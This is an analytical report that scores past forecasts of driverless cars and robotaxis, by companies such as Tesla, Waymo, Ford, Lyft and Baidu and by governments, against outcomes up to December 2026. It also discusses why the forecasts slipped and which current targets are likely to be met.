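A forecast counts as met only if a service matches it in scale, location and whether a driver is present. Neither supervised cars nor a demonstration would meet a forecast of a driverless fleet. Remote assistance does not disqualify a service, because SAE allows it at Level 4. If a company made a forecast about its own cars, only those cars can meet it.

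The slip is the number of years between the deadline and the date the forecast came true. A plus sign means the forecast had not come true by 5 December 2026, so the slip is still growing. For a claim such as "by 2020", the deadline is the end of that year, which favours the forecaster.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Slip (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | "count on one hand the number of years" until people can experience it | September 2017 | Driverless rides open to the public in Phoenix, October 2020 | 3.0 |
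| Nissan, August 2013 | "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" | End of 2020 | Driver assistance only | 5.9+ |
| Chris Urmson, Google, October 2015 | Self-driving car on sale in about four years | October 2019 | None on sale | 7.2+ |
| Elon Musk, December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | December 2017 | Customers must still supervise | 9.0+ |
| Ford, August 2016 | "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle for ride sharing | End of 2021 | Never launched | 4.9+ |
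| Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | September 2021 | Nearly all rides still have drivers | 5.2+ |
| Elon Musk, October 2016 | Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | No driverless crossing | 8.9+ |
| British government, November 2017 | Fully self-driving cars on the roads, with no human operator | End of 2021 | Services still have a person at the wheel | 4.9+ |
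| General Motors for Cruise, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities | End of 2019 | Small service from 2022, since closed | 6.9+ |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production | About the end of 2022 | About 4,000 cars of all kinds | 3.9+ |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | "over a million robo taxis on the road" | End of 2020 | 1,507 registered in Texas | 5.9+ |
| Baidu, November 2021 | Apollo Go in 65 cities | End of 2025 | 30 cities, including test sites | 0.9+ |
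| Elon Musk, July 2025 | Service for "probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | Parts of a few metropolitan areas | 0.9+ |
| Waymo, late 2025 | Five named American cities in 2026 | End of 2026 | All five served | 0 |

### What the companies promised

In October 2015, Musk predicted that fully autonomous cars were about three years away, and by December he had cut that to two, according to Electrek (2015). *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) describes a car that would drive on any road in any condition. Carscoops reports that he allowed another year for regulators, or more than five in some places. The two-year forecast plus five years for regulators ran out in December 2022.

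Musk's forecast of a coast-to-coast drive was also missed. Fehrenbacher (2016) reports that Musk said every new Tesla had Level 5 capability and expected the trip by the end of 2017. The phrase "a single touch" appears in *Elon Musk says fully self-driving Tesla cars already being built*, a news report archived by News Sniffer. In February 2018, Musk thought the drive could happen in three months, or six at most, according to Gizmodo. At the end of 2025, a Tesla owner reported crossing from Los Angeles to South Carolina without taking over, though the owner sat in the driver's seat and remained responsible for the car.

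In the October 2015 talk, Musk suggested judging progress in AI by whether your predictions move closer or further away each year. Between December 2015 and April 2019, he moved his date for driverless Teslas from December 2017 to the end of 2020. The date slipped three years in a little over three years, so by his own test the goal had barely come closer.

Nissan (2013) was vaguer. It described a car that would need "less input from the driver", so on a lenient reading the hands-off motorway assistance Nissan began selling in Japan in 2019 could count. But *Nissan to have self-driving car on market in 2020* (2013) took the announcement to mean cars fully controlled by their computers. Vision Systems Design's *NASA partners with Nissan on self-driving cars* later gave the target as cars that could handle nearly all situations, including city driving, and Nissan has not sold such a car.

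*Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reports that the car would have no steering wheel or pedals and would go to commercial fleets first and consumers later. In its press release, which Electrek reproduced, Ford also promised high volume. Instead, Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI in 2022.

Lyft co-founder John Zimmer predicted in his essay *Lyft Co-Founder* that a "fully autonomous" fleet would provide most Lyft rides within five years, which rules out counting cars with safety drivers. Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) also reports his predictions that self-driving cars would handle all Lyft rides within ten years and that private car ownership would end in large cities by 2025. All three deadlines have passed. In April 2021, five months before the five-year deadline, Lyft agreed to sell its self-driving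 division to Toyota.

General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would launch robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, two and a half years late, with a small fleet that ran at night. The service grew, but GM closed the business before it reached the promised scale.

Waymo's 2018 orders are harder to score because they specified only maximums. The company planned for up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a potential million trips a day, and separately for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the whole fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. Waymo provides about 540,000 rides a week, or about 8% of a million a day. It now reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, which would mean reaching the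 Jaguar figure about five years late. The 2026 target already looks out of reach, since Waymo had only 4,488 driverless cars in mid-November.

In 2021, Baidu planned to expand Apollo Go to 65 cities by 2025 and 100 by 2030. 杨 reports that it was in 30 cities in October 2026, less than half the 2025 target even with test sites included.

Many reports of Musk's 2025 forecast left out a qualification. Fortune (2025) quotes the claim about half the population. Michigan Public's *Tesla profits slide 16%, despite Elon Musk's pivot back to his companies* (2025) includes the next sentence, in which Musk calls it a goal that depends on regulatory approval. Tesla did not come close to even the goal. A year later it served parts of six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, often away from the centre, according to Kirkham and Sriram (2026) in *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Those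 six areas have about 31 million residents, or 9% of Americans, and most of those residents lived outside the service zones.

Tesla also missed a target only six months away. In January 2026 it planned to expand to seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June. Kirkham and Sriram report that it reached three by then and two more on 21 July.

Waymo's more recent forecasts have been more accurate. It promised service in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando for 2026, and *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists all five among the areas with commercial driverless service. Waymo will almost certainly miss its 2026 target for Washington, and it missed its September start in London.

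### A clear miss: one million Tesla robotaxis

Musk told investors on 22 April 2019 that there would be more than a million robotaxis "next year for sure", though not with approval everywhere, according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019). He planned to create them through a software update to cars that customers already owned. The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year* reports that he expected the technology to be ready between April and June 2020 and a few states to approve it by the end of that year.

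The forecast overstated the size of the fleet by a factor of more than 600. IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) reports that Texas had 1,507 registered driverless Teslas in mid-November 2026, slightly more than half of them Cybercabs, and that Waymo had 1,321 cars there. Some registered cars may not be carrying passengers, so Tesla's working fleet may be much smaller. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October Waymo was still driving seven times as many robotaxi miles a week as Tesla nationwide.

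The need for regulatory approval does not excuse Musk's missed forecast of Tesla robotaxis by 2020. The forecast required approval only "somewhere", the word he is quoted as using in Autocar's *Elon Musk claims Tesla will have robotaxis on roads by 2020* (2019). Texas had allowed driverless cars without a state permit since 2017, so Tesla could have started there in 2020 if the cars had been ready.

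In Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, mileage without a safety monitor begins on 22 January 2026. So even the modest part of the forecast, that Tesla would have some working robotaxis in 2020, came true about five years late. Counting customers' cars that run Tesla's supervised system would bring the number above a million, but their owners still have to watch the road, so these cars don't fulfil the forecast.

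### A matter of reading: Brin's five years

Sergey Brin spoke at Google in September 2012, when Governor Jerry Brown signed California's first law on testing self-driving cars. He said "you can count on one hand the number of years" before people would be able to experience self-driving cars (Mountain View Voice, 2012). The forecast is hard to judge because it is unclear who counts as "people" and what counts as "experience".

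A ride with a test driver on board cannot be enough. Steve Mahan had already had one that year, in the driver's seat of a Google Prius with a police escort, as Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) recounts, and Brin himself had been driven around by one of the cars. He must have meant something that did not yet exist. At least three readings remain:

| Reading | Came true | Slip (years) |
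|---|---|---|
| An invited outsider rides with nobody driving | October 2015, Austin | 1.9 early |
| The public can ride with nobody driving, somewhere | October 2020, Phoenix | 3.0 |
| The public can do so in most places | Not yet | 9.2+ |

The middle reading fits best. "People" suggests more than one friend of the project, but Brin named no place and promised no national service. He also said that a broad group of employees would test the cars within a year and that the general public would get the technology several years later. That is roughly what happened, but it took longer than he predicted.

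Brin made a second forecast at the same event, that self-driving cars would be commercially available within a decade. Waymo met it two years early if paid taxi rides count, but customers still cannot buy a self-driving car. Brin also said that the software made the driver take control in construction zones, which were still keeping Waymo off California's freeways 14 years later.

### Did forecasters with less to sell do better?

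In 2015 most car executives thought a commercial self-driving car was at least a decade away, according to Fortune (2015). Urmson, who led Google's project, wanted his 12-year-old son never to need a driving licence. Leftlane News' *Musk* puts the carmakers' consensus at 2025 to 2030. For private cars, the carmakers' forecast was much more accurate than Google's or Tesla's, though the early end of the range has already passed.

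The carmakers had a stake in the question because they made their money from cars that people drive. The consensus broke down eight months after Musk's two-year forecast, when Ford promised a driverless vehicle for 2021. Ford had as much to gain from looking modern as a start-up did.

Governments had less to sell than companies did, but they wanted investment. Britain missed its 2021 target as completely as Ford missed its own for the same year. The closest Britain came was a demonstration in Oxford in 2022, when the software company Oxbotica ran an empty vehicle on public roads. In August 2022 the government announced a wider rollout by 2025, and it missed that target too.

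Official roadmaps elsewhere were more cautious and did better:

- **European Union:** In 2018 the Commission expected cars that could drive themselves in some motorway situations by 2020. Germany approved the first such car, a Level 3 Mercedes for slow traffic, in December 2021, about a year late. The Commission also expected driverless mobility to be commonplace by 2030, which now looks very unlikely.
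- **China:** In February 2020, eleven government bodies set two goals for 2025. One was commercial use of Level 4 vehicles in particular environments, and the robotaxi services in Wuhan and Guangzhou met it. The other was large-scale production of Level 3 cars. China missed that, because it approved its first two models only in December 2025 and for designated fleets.

Most forecasts by consultancies and think tanks were for dates that have not yet arrived. In 2016 McKinsey said that up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous. That would be about 12 million cars, roughly a thousand times the number of robotaxis that the leading American and Chinese companies now have in total. RethinkX, a think tank, forecast in 2017 that self-driving fleets would provide 95% of American passenger miles within ten years of regulatory approval, which it expected to mean by 2030. Waymo now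 drives 200 million miles a year, about 0.006% of the distance that American vehicles cover. Neither organisation was selling robotaxis, but both forecasts look likely to be at least as wrong as those of the companies that were.

Experts have been more cautious in surveys. In 2016 a group led by Katja Grace asked machine learning specialists when AI would drive trucks better and more cheaply than people could. The median answer was 2027, which is still a year away. In a McKinsey survey published in January 2024, industry leaders expected large-scale robotaxi services by 2030. Their dates were two to three years later than those in a similar 2021 survey, so their forecasts had slipped about as fast as Musk's.

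Companies seem to have named early dates partly because they had something to sell, but a government with the same deadline did no better. Official goals were more successful when they were for limited uses of automation, such as driving in a traffic jam or in one part of a city.

### The pessimism of 2022 and 2023

By late 2022 opinion had turned pessimistic. When Argo AI closed that October, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless vehicles at scale were a long way off. A year later California suspended Cruise. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. But the order applied only to Cruise, and Waymo kept operating in San Francisco.

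Waymo's weekly rides grew from about 10,000 in mid-2023 to roughly 540,000 in September 2026, doubling about every seven months on average. Growth slowed during that period, and rides took about 15 months to double from the 250,000 a week that Waymo reported in April 2025. Still, anyone who concluded from Cruise's failure that the industry was finished was wrong within about a year.

The pessimists' forecasts are hard to score because few gave dates. Farley's remark may be right, since no operator has yet shown a company-wide profit. The pessimists were also right about Argo and Cruise, neither of which recovered. But they wrongly treated the failure of these two carmaker-backed projects as evidence about a competitor with different software and a richer parent.

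### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, which he has promised to score every year until 2050. Most give the earliest year something could happen. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judges that the predictions have held up well and that he was slightly too optimistic across all the subjects.

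For robotaxis, the outcomes are mixed:

| Prediction | No earlier than | Outcome | Result under the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limited driverless taxi service in a major US city | 2021 | Phoenix suburbs in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 | Right, unless the suburbs count |
| Such services in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 | Right |
| In 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo in 14 cities, September 2026 | Not yet due, but looks right |
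| A US city service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | San Francisco, by 2024 | About eight years too pessimistic |

Brooks only partly accepts the last verdict. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he predicted, eight years earlier than he forecast, but objects that staff help the cars remotely and that Waymo sometimes chooses where to drop him off. His objection to the drop-offs is fair, but his standard on remote help is stricter than SAE's.

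The form of these predictions also favours a pessimist. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event happens before then, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens. Brooks took a larger risk when he predicted that some major city would ban human drivers and parking from a substantial area between 2027 and 2031, because he would be wrong if the ban came too early or too late.

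More recently, he has been too pessimistic. In January 2026 he called Tesla "years away from any realistic deployment" of a robotaxi without a steering wheel. Tesla put the Cybercab into service in Austin eight months later.

Brooks also keeps a list of 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by 2025, and by his count none has come true, even late.

### Typical slip and spread

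The median slip in the main table is about five years, with a range of zero to nine. Twelve of the 14 forecasts are still unmet, so the final median will be higher. Four of the 14 came from Musk, but leaving those out only lowers the median from 5.1 to 4.9 years.

Slip is a poor way to compare old forecasts with new ones. Musk's 2015 claim has a slip of 9.0 years and his 2025 claim 0.9 years, mostly because the earlier claim's deadline passed much longer ago. A better comparison is how much of its promised scale each company has reached. Tesla's registered fleet in Texas is 0.15% of the million cars promised, Waymo has a fifth of the 20,000 cars it planned, and Apollo Go operates in 46% of the 65 cities it planned.

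The table gives little evidence of a regional difference. The median slip for the 11 American forecasts is 5.2 years, but Britain, China and Japan have only one forecast each. Baidu's slip is small mainly because its deadline was late. All five forecasts due in 2020 or 2021 failed, and they came from an American electric carmaker, a Japanese carmaker, an old Detroit company, a ride-hailing firm and the British government.

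The table lists famous forecasts, many of which became famous because they were bold and then failed. It therefore overstates how often forecasts fail. A random sample would include more modest plans, such as opening in a named city the next year, which rarely make headlines when they succeed. The table is better evidence about the forecasts that reached the public, which were also the most likely to shape expectations.

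## Why the forecasts failed, and how to read current ones

Many of the people who made the missed forecasts knew the technology well, but they underestimated rare situations, read too much into demonstrations and left out steps unrelated to software. They also had reasons to name early dates, and loose wording made a miss easier to deny. Some of these causes matter less now than they did in 2015.

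### Rare situations take most of the time

A car that handles 99% of situations looks almost finished, but most of the work may still lie ahead. Suppose each robotaxi meets 1,000 situations a day that call for a decision, and engineers need ten examples of a problem before they can fix it. At first the car handles about 89% of situations. The remaining problems fall into groups:

| Types of problem | How often each type occurs | Share handled once fixed | Time to collect examples, 100 cars | Time, 4,000 cars |
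|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 situations | 99% | 15 minutes | 22 seconds |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 1 day | 36 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 99.99% | 100 days | 2.5 days |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 27 years | 8 months |

A fleet of 100 cars meets 100,000 situations a day and needs only 1,000 to see each common problem ten times on average, so the first row takes 15 minutes. For the last row, the fleet needs a billion situations. Each group causes a tenth as many failures as the one before, but each problem in it is 100 times rarer. The figures are invented, but the pattern appears whenever many problems remain and each is rare. A fleet of 4,000 cars that could handle 99.999% of situations would still meet 40 a day that it could not.

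A high percentage of self-steering can be misleading. In 1995, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia reported that their neural network also steered for about 98% of a typical drive in New Jersey. Neither car was close to driving without a person, but the matching figures do not rule out progress over those 21 years, because Nvidia's route included local roads.

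The example may be too pessimistic, because it treats every problem as separate. A system that has learned to give way to one kind of ambulance will probably cope with others, and companies can train their software on rare events in simulation. 杨 reports that Pony.ai's technology chief, Lou Tiancheng, says the company's software learns to handle them this way. The last column also shows how much a large fleet helps.

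A shortage of examples cannot fully explain Waymo's trouble with roadworks, because roadworks are common. Its cars were still entering closed freeway lanes in November 2026, after more than 200 million driverless miles and a software fix in June.

### Demonstrations on chosen routes

If a car can complete 900 of a city's 1,000 possible routes without help, a company that picks its route from those 900 can give a perfect demonstration every time. A taxi service using the same car would strand 100 passengers if it received one order for each route.

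A demonstration can precede a public driverless service by years. Five years passed between Steve Mahan's ride alone in a Google prototype and the first driverless service open to the public. An empty vehicle drove itself in a demonstration in Oxford in 2022, but Britain still has no driverless taxi service.

A demonstration proves that something is possible, and Google's early lead correctly suggested who would open a service first in the United States. An early lead was a less reliable indicator in China, where AutoX carried passengers without a driver before Baidu did but is not among today's three leading operators.

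Pilots with selected passengers call for similar caution. Uber and Momenta choose their riders in Munich and drive them between fixed stops, so even a faultless record there would be little evidence that the cars can handle trips between any two addresses in the city.

### Permission, vehicles and profit

Many forecasters predicted when the software would work and used that as the launch date for the service. But a service also needs permits, cars and money. If the software and these three other requirements each have an 80% chance of being ready on time, and the delays are unrelated, the chance that all four are ready on time is 0.8⁴, or 41%. So a forecaster can be fairly confident about each requirement and still be more likely than not to miss the date.

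London shows how the need for permission can delay a launch. According to Kersley's *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (2026), the British government had promised robotaxi services there by spring 2026. Popa reports that the permit scheme opened on 15 May and that no operator had completed the first stage by early September. Any permit also needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL). In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide but had given no date for publishing it. Kersley also lists technical problems among the causes, so TfL may be only partly responsible for the delay.

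Pony.ai had to find other income while it waited for robotaxis to grow. In 2022 its chief executive, Peng Jun, told staff that the company's first aim was to survive, according to Huxiu's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). By 2024 self-driving trucks brought in $40 million, more than five times as much as robotaxis. Pony.ai also tried selling driver assistance to carmakers, but gave up in 2024, partly because its partners' models had not reached mass production.

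Waymo has been able to wait for a profit because Alphabet can absorb large losses. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Ford and General Motors stopped funding their robotaxi projects before either made a profit.

A lack of permits does not explain the older American failures well, since Texas allowed driverless cars from 2017. Permits matter more now because several companies have systems that work.

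### What an early date was worth

A company benefits from an ambitious forecast immediately, while any consequences of missing it come years later. Ten days after Musk's April 2019 forecast of a million robotaxis, Tesla began raising more than $2 billion from investors. CNBC reported that Musk told them on a call that self-driving would make Tesla a $500 billion company. In May 2018, while General Motors was still promising robotaxis for the following year, SoftBank agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, and GM's shares rose about 13% in a day.

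These cases show that investors valued self-driving cars, but they don't show that executives announced dates they didn't believe. An early date probably also helped companies recruit, since engineers would rather join a project that is about to launch, but that effect is harder to measure.

Incentives also cannot explain why people with nothing to sell make the same mistake. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this mistake the planning fallacy. People imagine how their own project will unfold and neglect how long similar projects took. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested this in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went badly, and took 56.

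The usual way to correct an optimistic forecast is to start from the record of similar projects and adjust from there. For self-driving cars, Rodney Brooks's January 2026 review of executives' forecasts and the slipping dates in McKinsey's expert surveys both support adding years to the forecast date of a first launch. The famous forecasts slipped by a median of about five years, which is too much to add to an ordinary plan.

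### Definitions that move

On 3 September 2026 Uber and Wayve held a party in London. Kersley reports that early invitations described it as celebrating "autonomous rides in the city for the first time". Kersley counted 12 cars, all with drivers, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. The Associated Press described the cars as London's first self-driving taxi service and illustrated the story with a picture of a driver ready to take the wheel.

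The wording was defensible, because the software does most of the driving and a supervised service is real progress. But people could now disagree about whether a forecast of "autonomous taxis in London in 2026" had come true, depending on whether they had expected the driver's seat to be empty.

City counts have the same weakness. Hong reports that in February Waymo said its new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026. It served six metropolitan areas at the time and listed 15 cities by late October. Waymo is far behind if "expand into" means carrying passengers, but it may succeed if mapping counts.

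The best protection is to fix the scoring rule before the deadline arrives.

### Forecasts that are still open

| Forecast | Position in early December 2026 | Step that could delay it | It is a miss if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: a million rides a week by the end of 2026 | Just over half a million | Return to freeways | No week in December reaches a million |
| Waymo: 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 | About 4,500 | Supply of vans | Fewer than 20,000 are in service |
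| Pony.ai: 3,500 cars by the end of 2026 | 2,768 at the end of September | Deliveries and permits | It has fewer on 31 December |
| London: driverless service in 2026 | Drivers still on board | TfL's consent | The public cannot ride without a driver by 31 December |
| Madrid: WeRide and Uber in 2026 | Permit for testing | Permission for commercial service | Nobody has paid for a ride by 31 December |
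| Madrid: Waymo and Bolt in 2027 | Preparing | Spanish approval | Either has no driverless passengers by the end of 2027 |
| Munich: Waymo in 2027 | Preparing | German approval of the system and area | The public cannot ride without a driver by the end of 2027 |

None of these forecasts has come true yet, and two of them look almost certain to fail within weeks.

To reach **a million rides a week** by the end of the year, Waymo would have to almost double its September total of roughly 540,000. If rides doubled every seven months, their average pace since 2023, it would reach a million in March 2027. If they doubled every 15 months, as they have recently, it would get there in the autumn of 2027. California's freeway ban makes the slower pace more likely. Around the previous suspension, weekly rides in the state fell by about an eighth from their April peak, based on Hubbard's figures, though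 other things may have contributed. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets after the ban. Even at the slower pace, Waymo would miss the deadline by less than a year, which is small by the industry's standards.

**Waymo's target of 20,000 cars** looks harder to reach. DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) reports that the company plans to buy them partly with $5 billion it borrowed in October. Another 15,500 Ojai vans would cost about $1.9 billion at Morgan Stanley's estimate of $125,000 each, so the loan would cover them. Supply is a greater risk than money. Waymo's recall filings covered 3,871 cars in June and 4,488 in November, an increase of about 120 a month, and the target requires about 1,150 a month. The bill in Congress could also stop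 Waymo from importing the van's body from China. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) reports that the Ojai was due in Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego by the end of 2026, so those launches are an early check on whether production is keeping up.

**Pony.ai's target of 3,500 cars** is the most likely to be met. Pony AI (2026) reported a fleet of 1,975 with its second-quarter results. The fleet had reached 2,768 by the end of September, which leaves 732 cars to add in the last quarter. Pony.ai repeated the target in its November results announcement, along with targets of deployment in 20 cities and robotaxi revenue 3.5 times that of 2025. The revenue target is the best test of the business, because the fleet count includes cars awaiting permits and Pony.ai uses "deployment" for cities where it is still testing. However, the revenue figure also includes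 sales of cars to partners.

London will almost certainly miss the 2026 target for self-driving passenger services. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee still described operators as aiming to start "later this year", but TfL has to publish guidance and consider an application before the government can issue a permit. Baidu and FreeNow have already set 2027 as the start date for their public service. The committee was also unconvinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's streets, so an operator may need local evidence first.

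TrustList's *Three robotaxi start dates for Madrid, and why 2027 is crowded* reports that Waymo aims to carry its first riders in Madrid in 2027, and that Bolt plans to start there the same year with Lucid cars and Nvidia software. WeRide and Uber hope to begin commercial operations in the city before the end of 2026, subject to further approvals. They could meet that forecast with a safety driver on board, in which case Madrid would still not have driverless taxis. TrustList reviewed 30 of its own reports on self-driving vehicles and found that 21 relied on a single source, usually the company involved.

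Munich has the most realistic timetable of the European cities because Waymo has allowed more than a year for mapping and tests before opening a public service. If the first passengers are employees or invited guests, Waymo will have kept a promise of "first rides" but not a promise of a service open to anyone.

In 2025 Goldman Sachs forecast about 35,000 robotaxis in the United States in 2030 and about 500,000 in China. The American fleet, counting only Waymo's 4,488 cars, would have to grow about 65% a year to reach that forecast, which is plausible if the supply of cars holds up. China's known fleet of roughly 5,500 would have to triple every year for four years. Pony.ai has recently grown faster than that, but the whole industry would have to triple each year despite low fares and the risk of another national pause in permits.

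In December 2024, the German government set a goal of having the world's largest continuous operating area for self-driving cars by 2028. Germany does not yet have one open to the public, and the time needed to approve the first areas could delay the goal. Germany will have missed it if a Chinese or American area is still larger at the end of 2028.

### Will newer software break the pattern?

Optimists argue that the past record is a poor guide because today's systems learn general driving skills instead of following rules that engineers write for each situation. They say this should let a company enter a new city with much less work. Lou makes this case for Pony.ai, which trains its software in simulation before the cars arrive.

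Waymo's recent growth supports the optimists. The company took three years to go from regular driverless testing near Phoenix to a service open to anyone. Going from the first invited riders to everyone took about six months in Dallas, according to Waymo, and six weeks in San Diego and Tampa. The Phoenix figure counts from testing rather than from the first invited riders, so comparing it with the others exaggerates the change, but the drop from Dallas to San Diego is real.

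Sceptics reply that companies have to repeat the same steps in every city. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August, it did not yet offer airport trips or freeway rides, and it described driverless freeway tests as the last step before offering freeway rides there. Three months later it stopped freeway rides everywhere. Better software also won't make TfL publish its guidance or a factory build vans faster. The optimists' argument is not new, either. Nvidia's engineers were already replacing hand-written driving rules with a neural network in 2016, the year Ford and Lyft promised driverless fleets for 2021.

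Both sides are right about different forecasts. Expecting a five-year delay is now much too pessimistic when an experienced company is opening in another American city that already permits its cars. A delay of a few months is more likely. The record of past delays is still a better guide when a company needs a new kind of permit, a new vehicle or a fleet several times its present size. Companies need a new kind of permit in London, Madrid and Munich, so a delay of a year or more in any of them would not be surprising even if the software were ready today.
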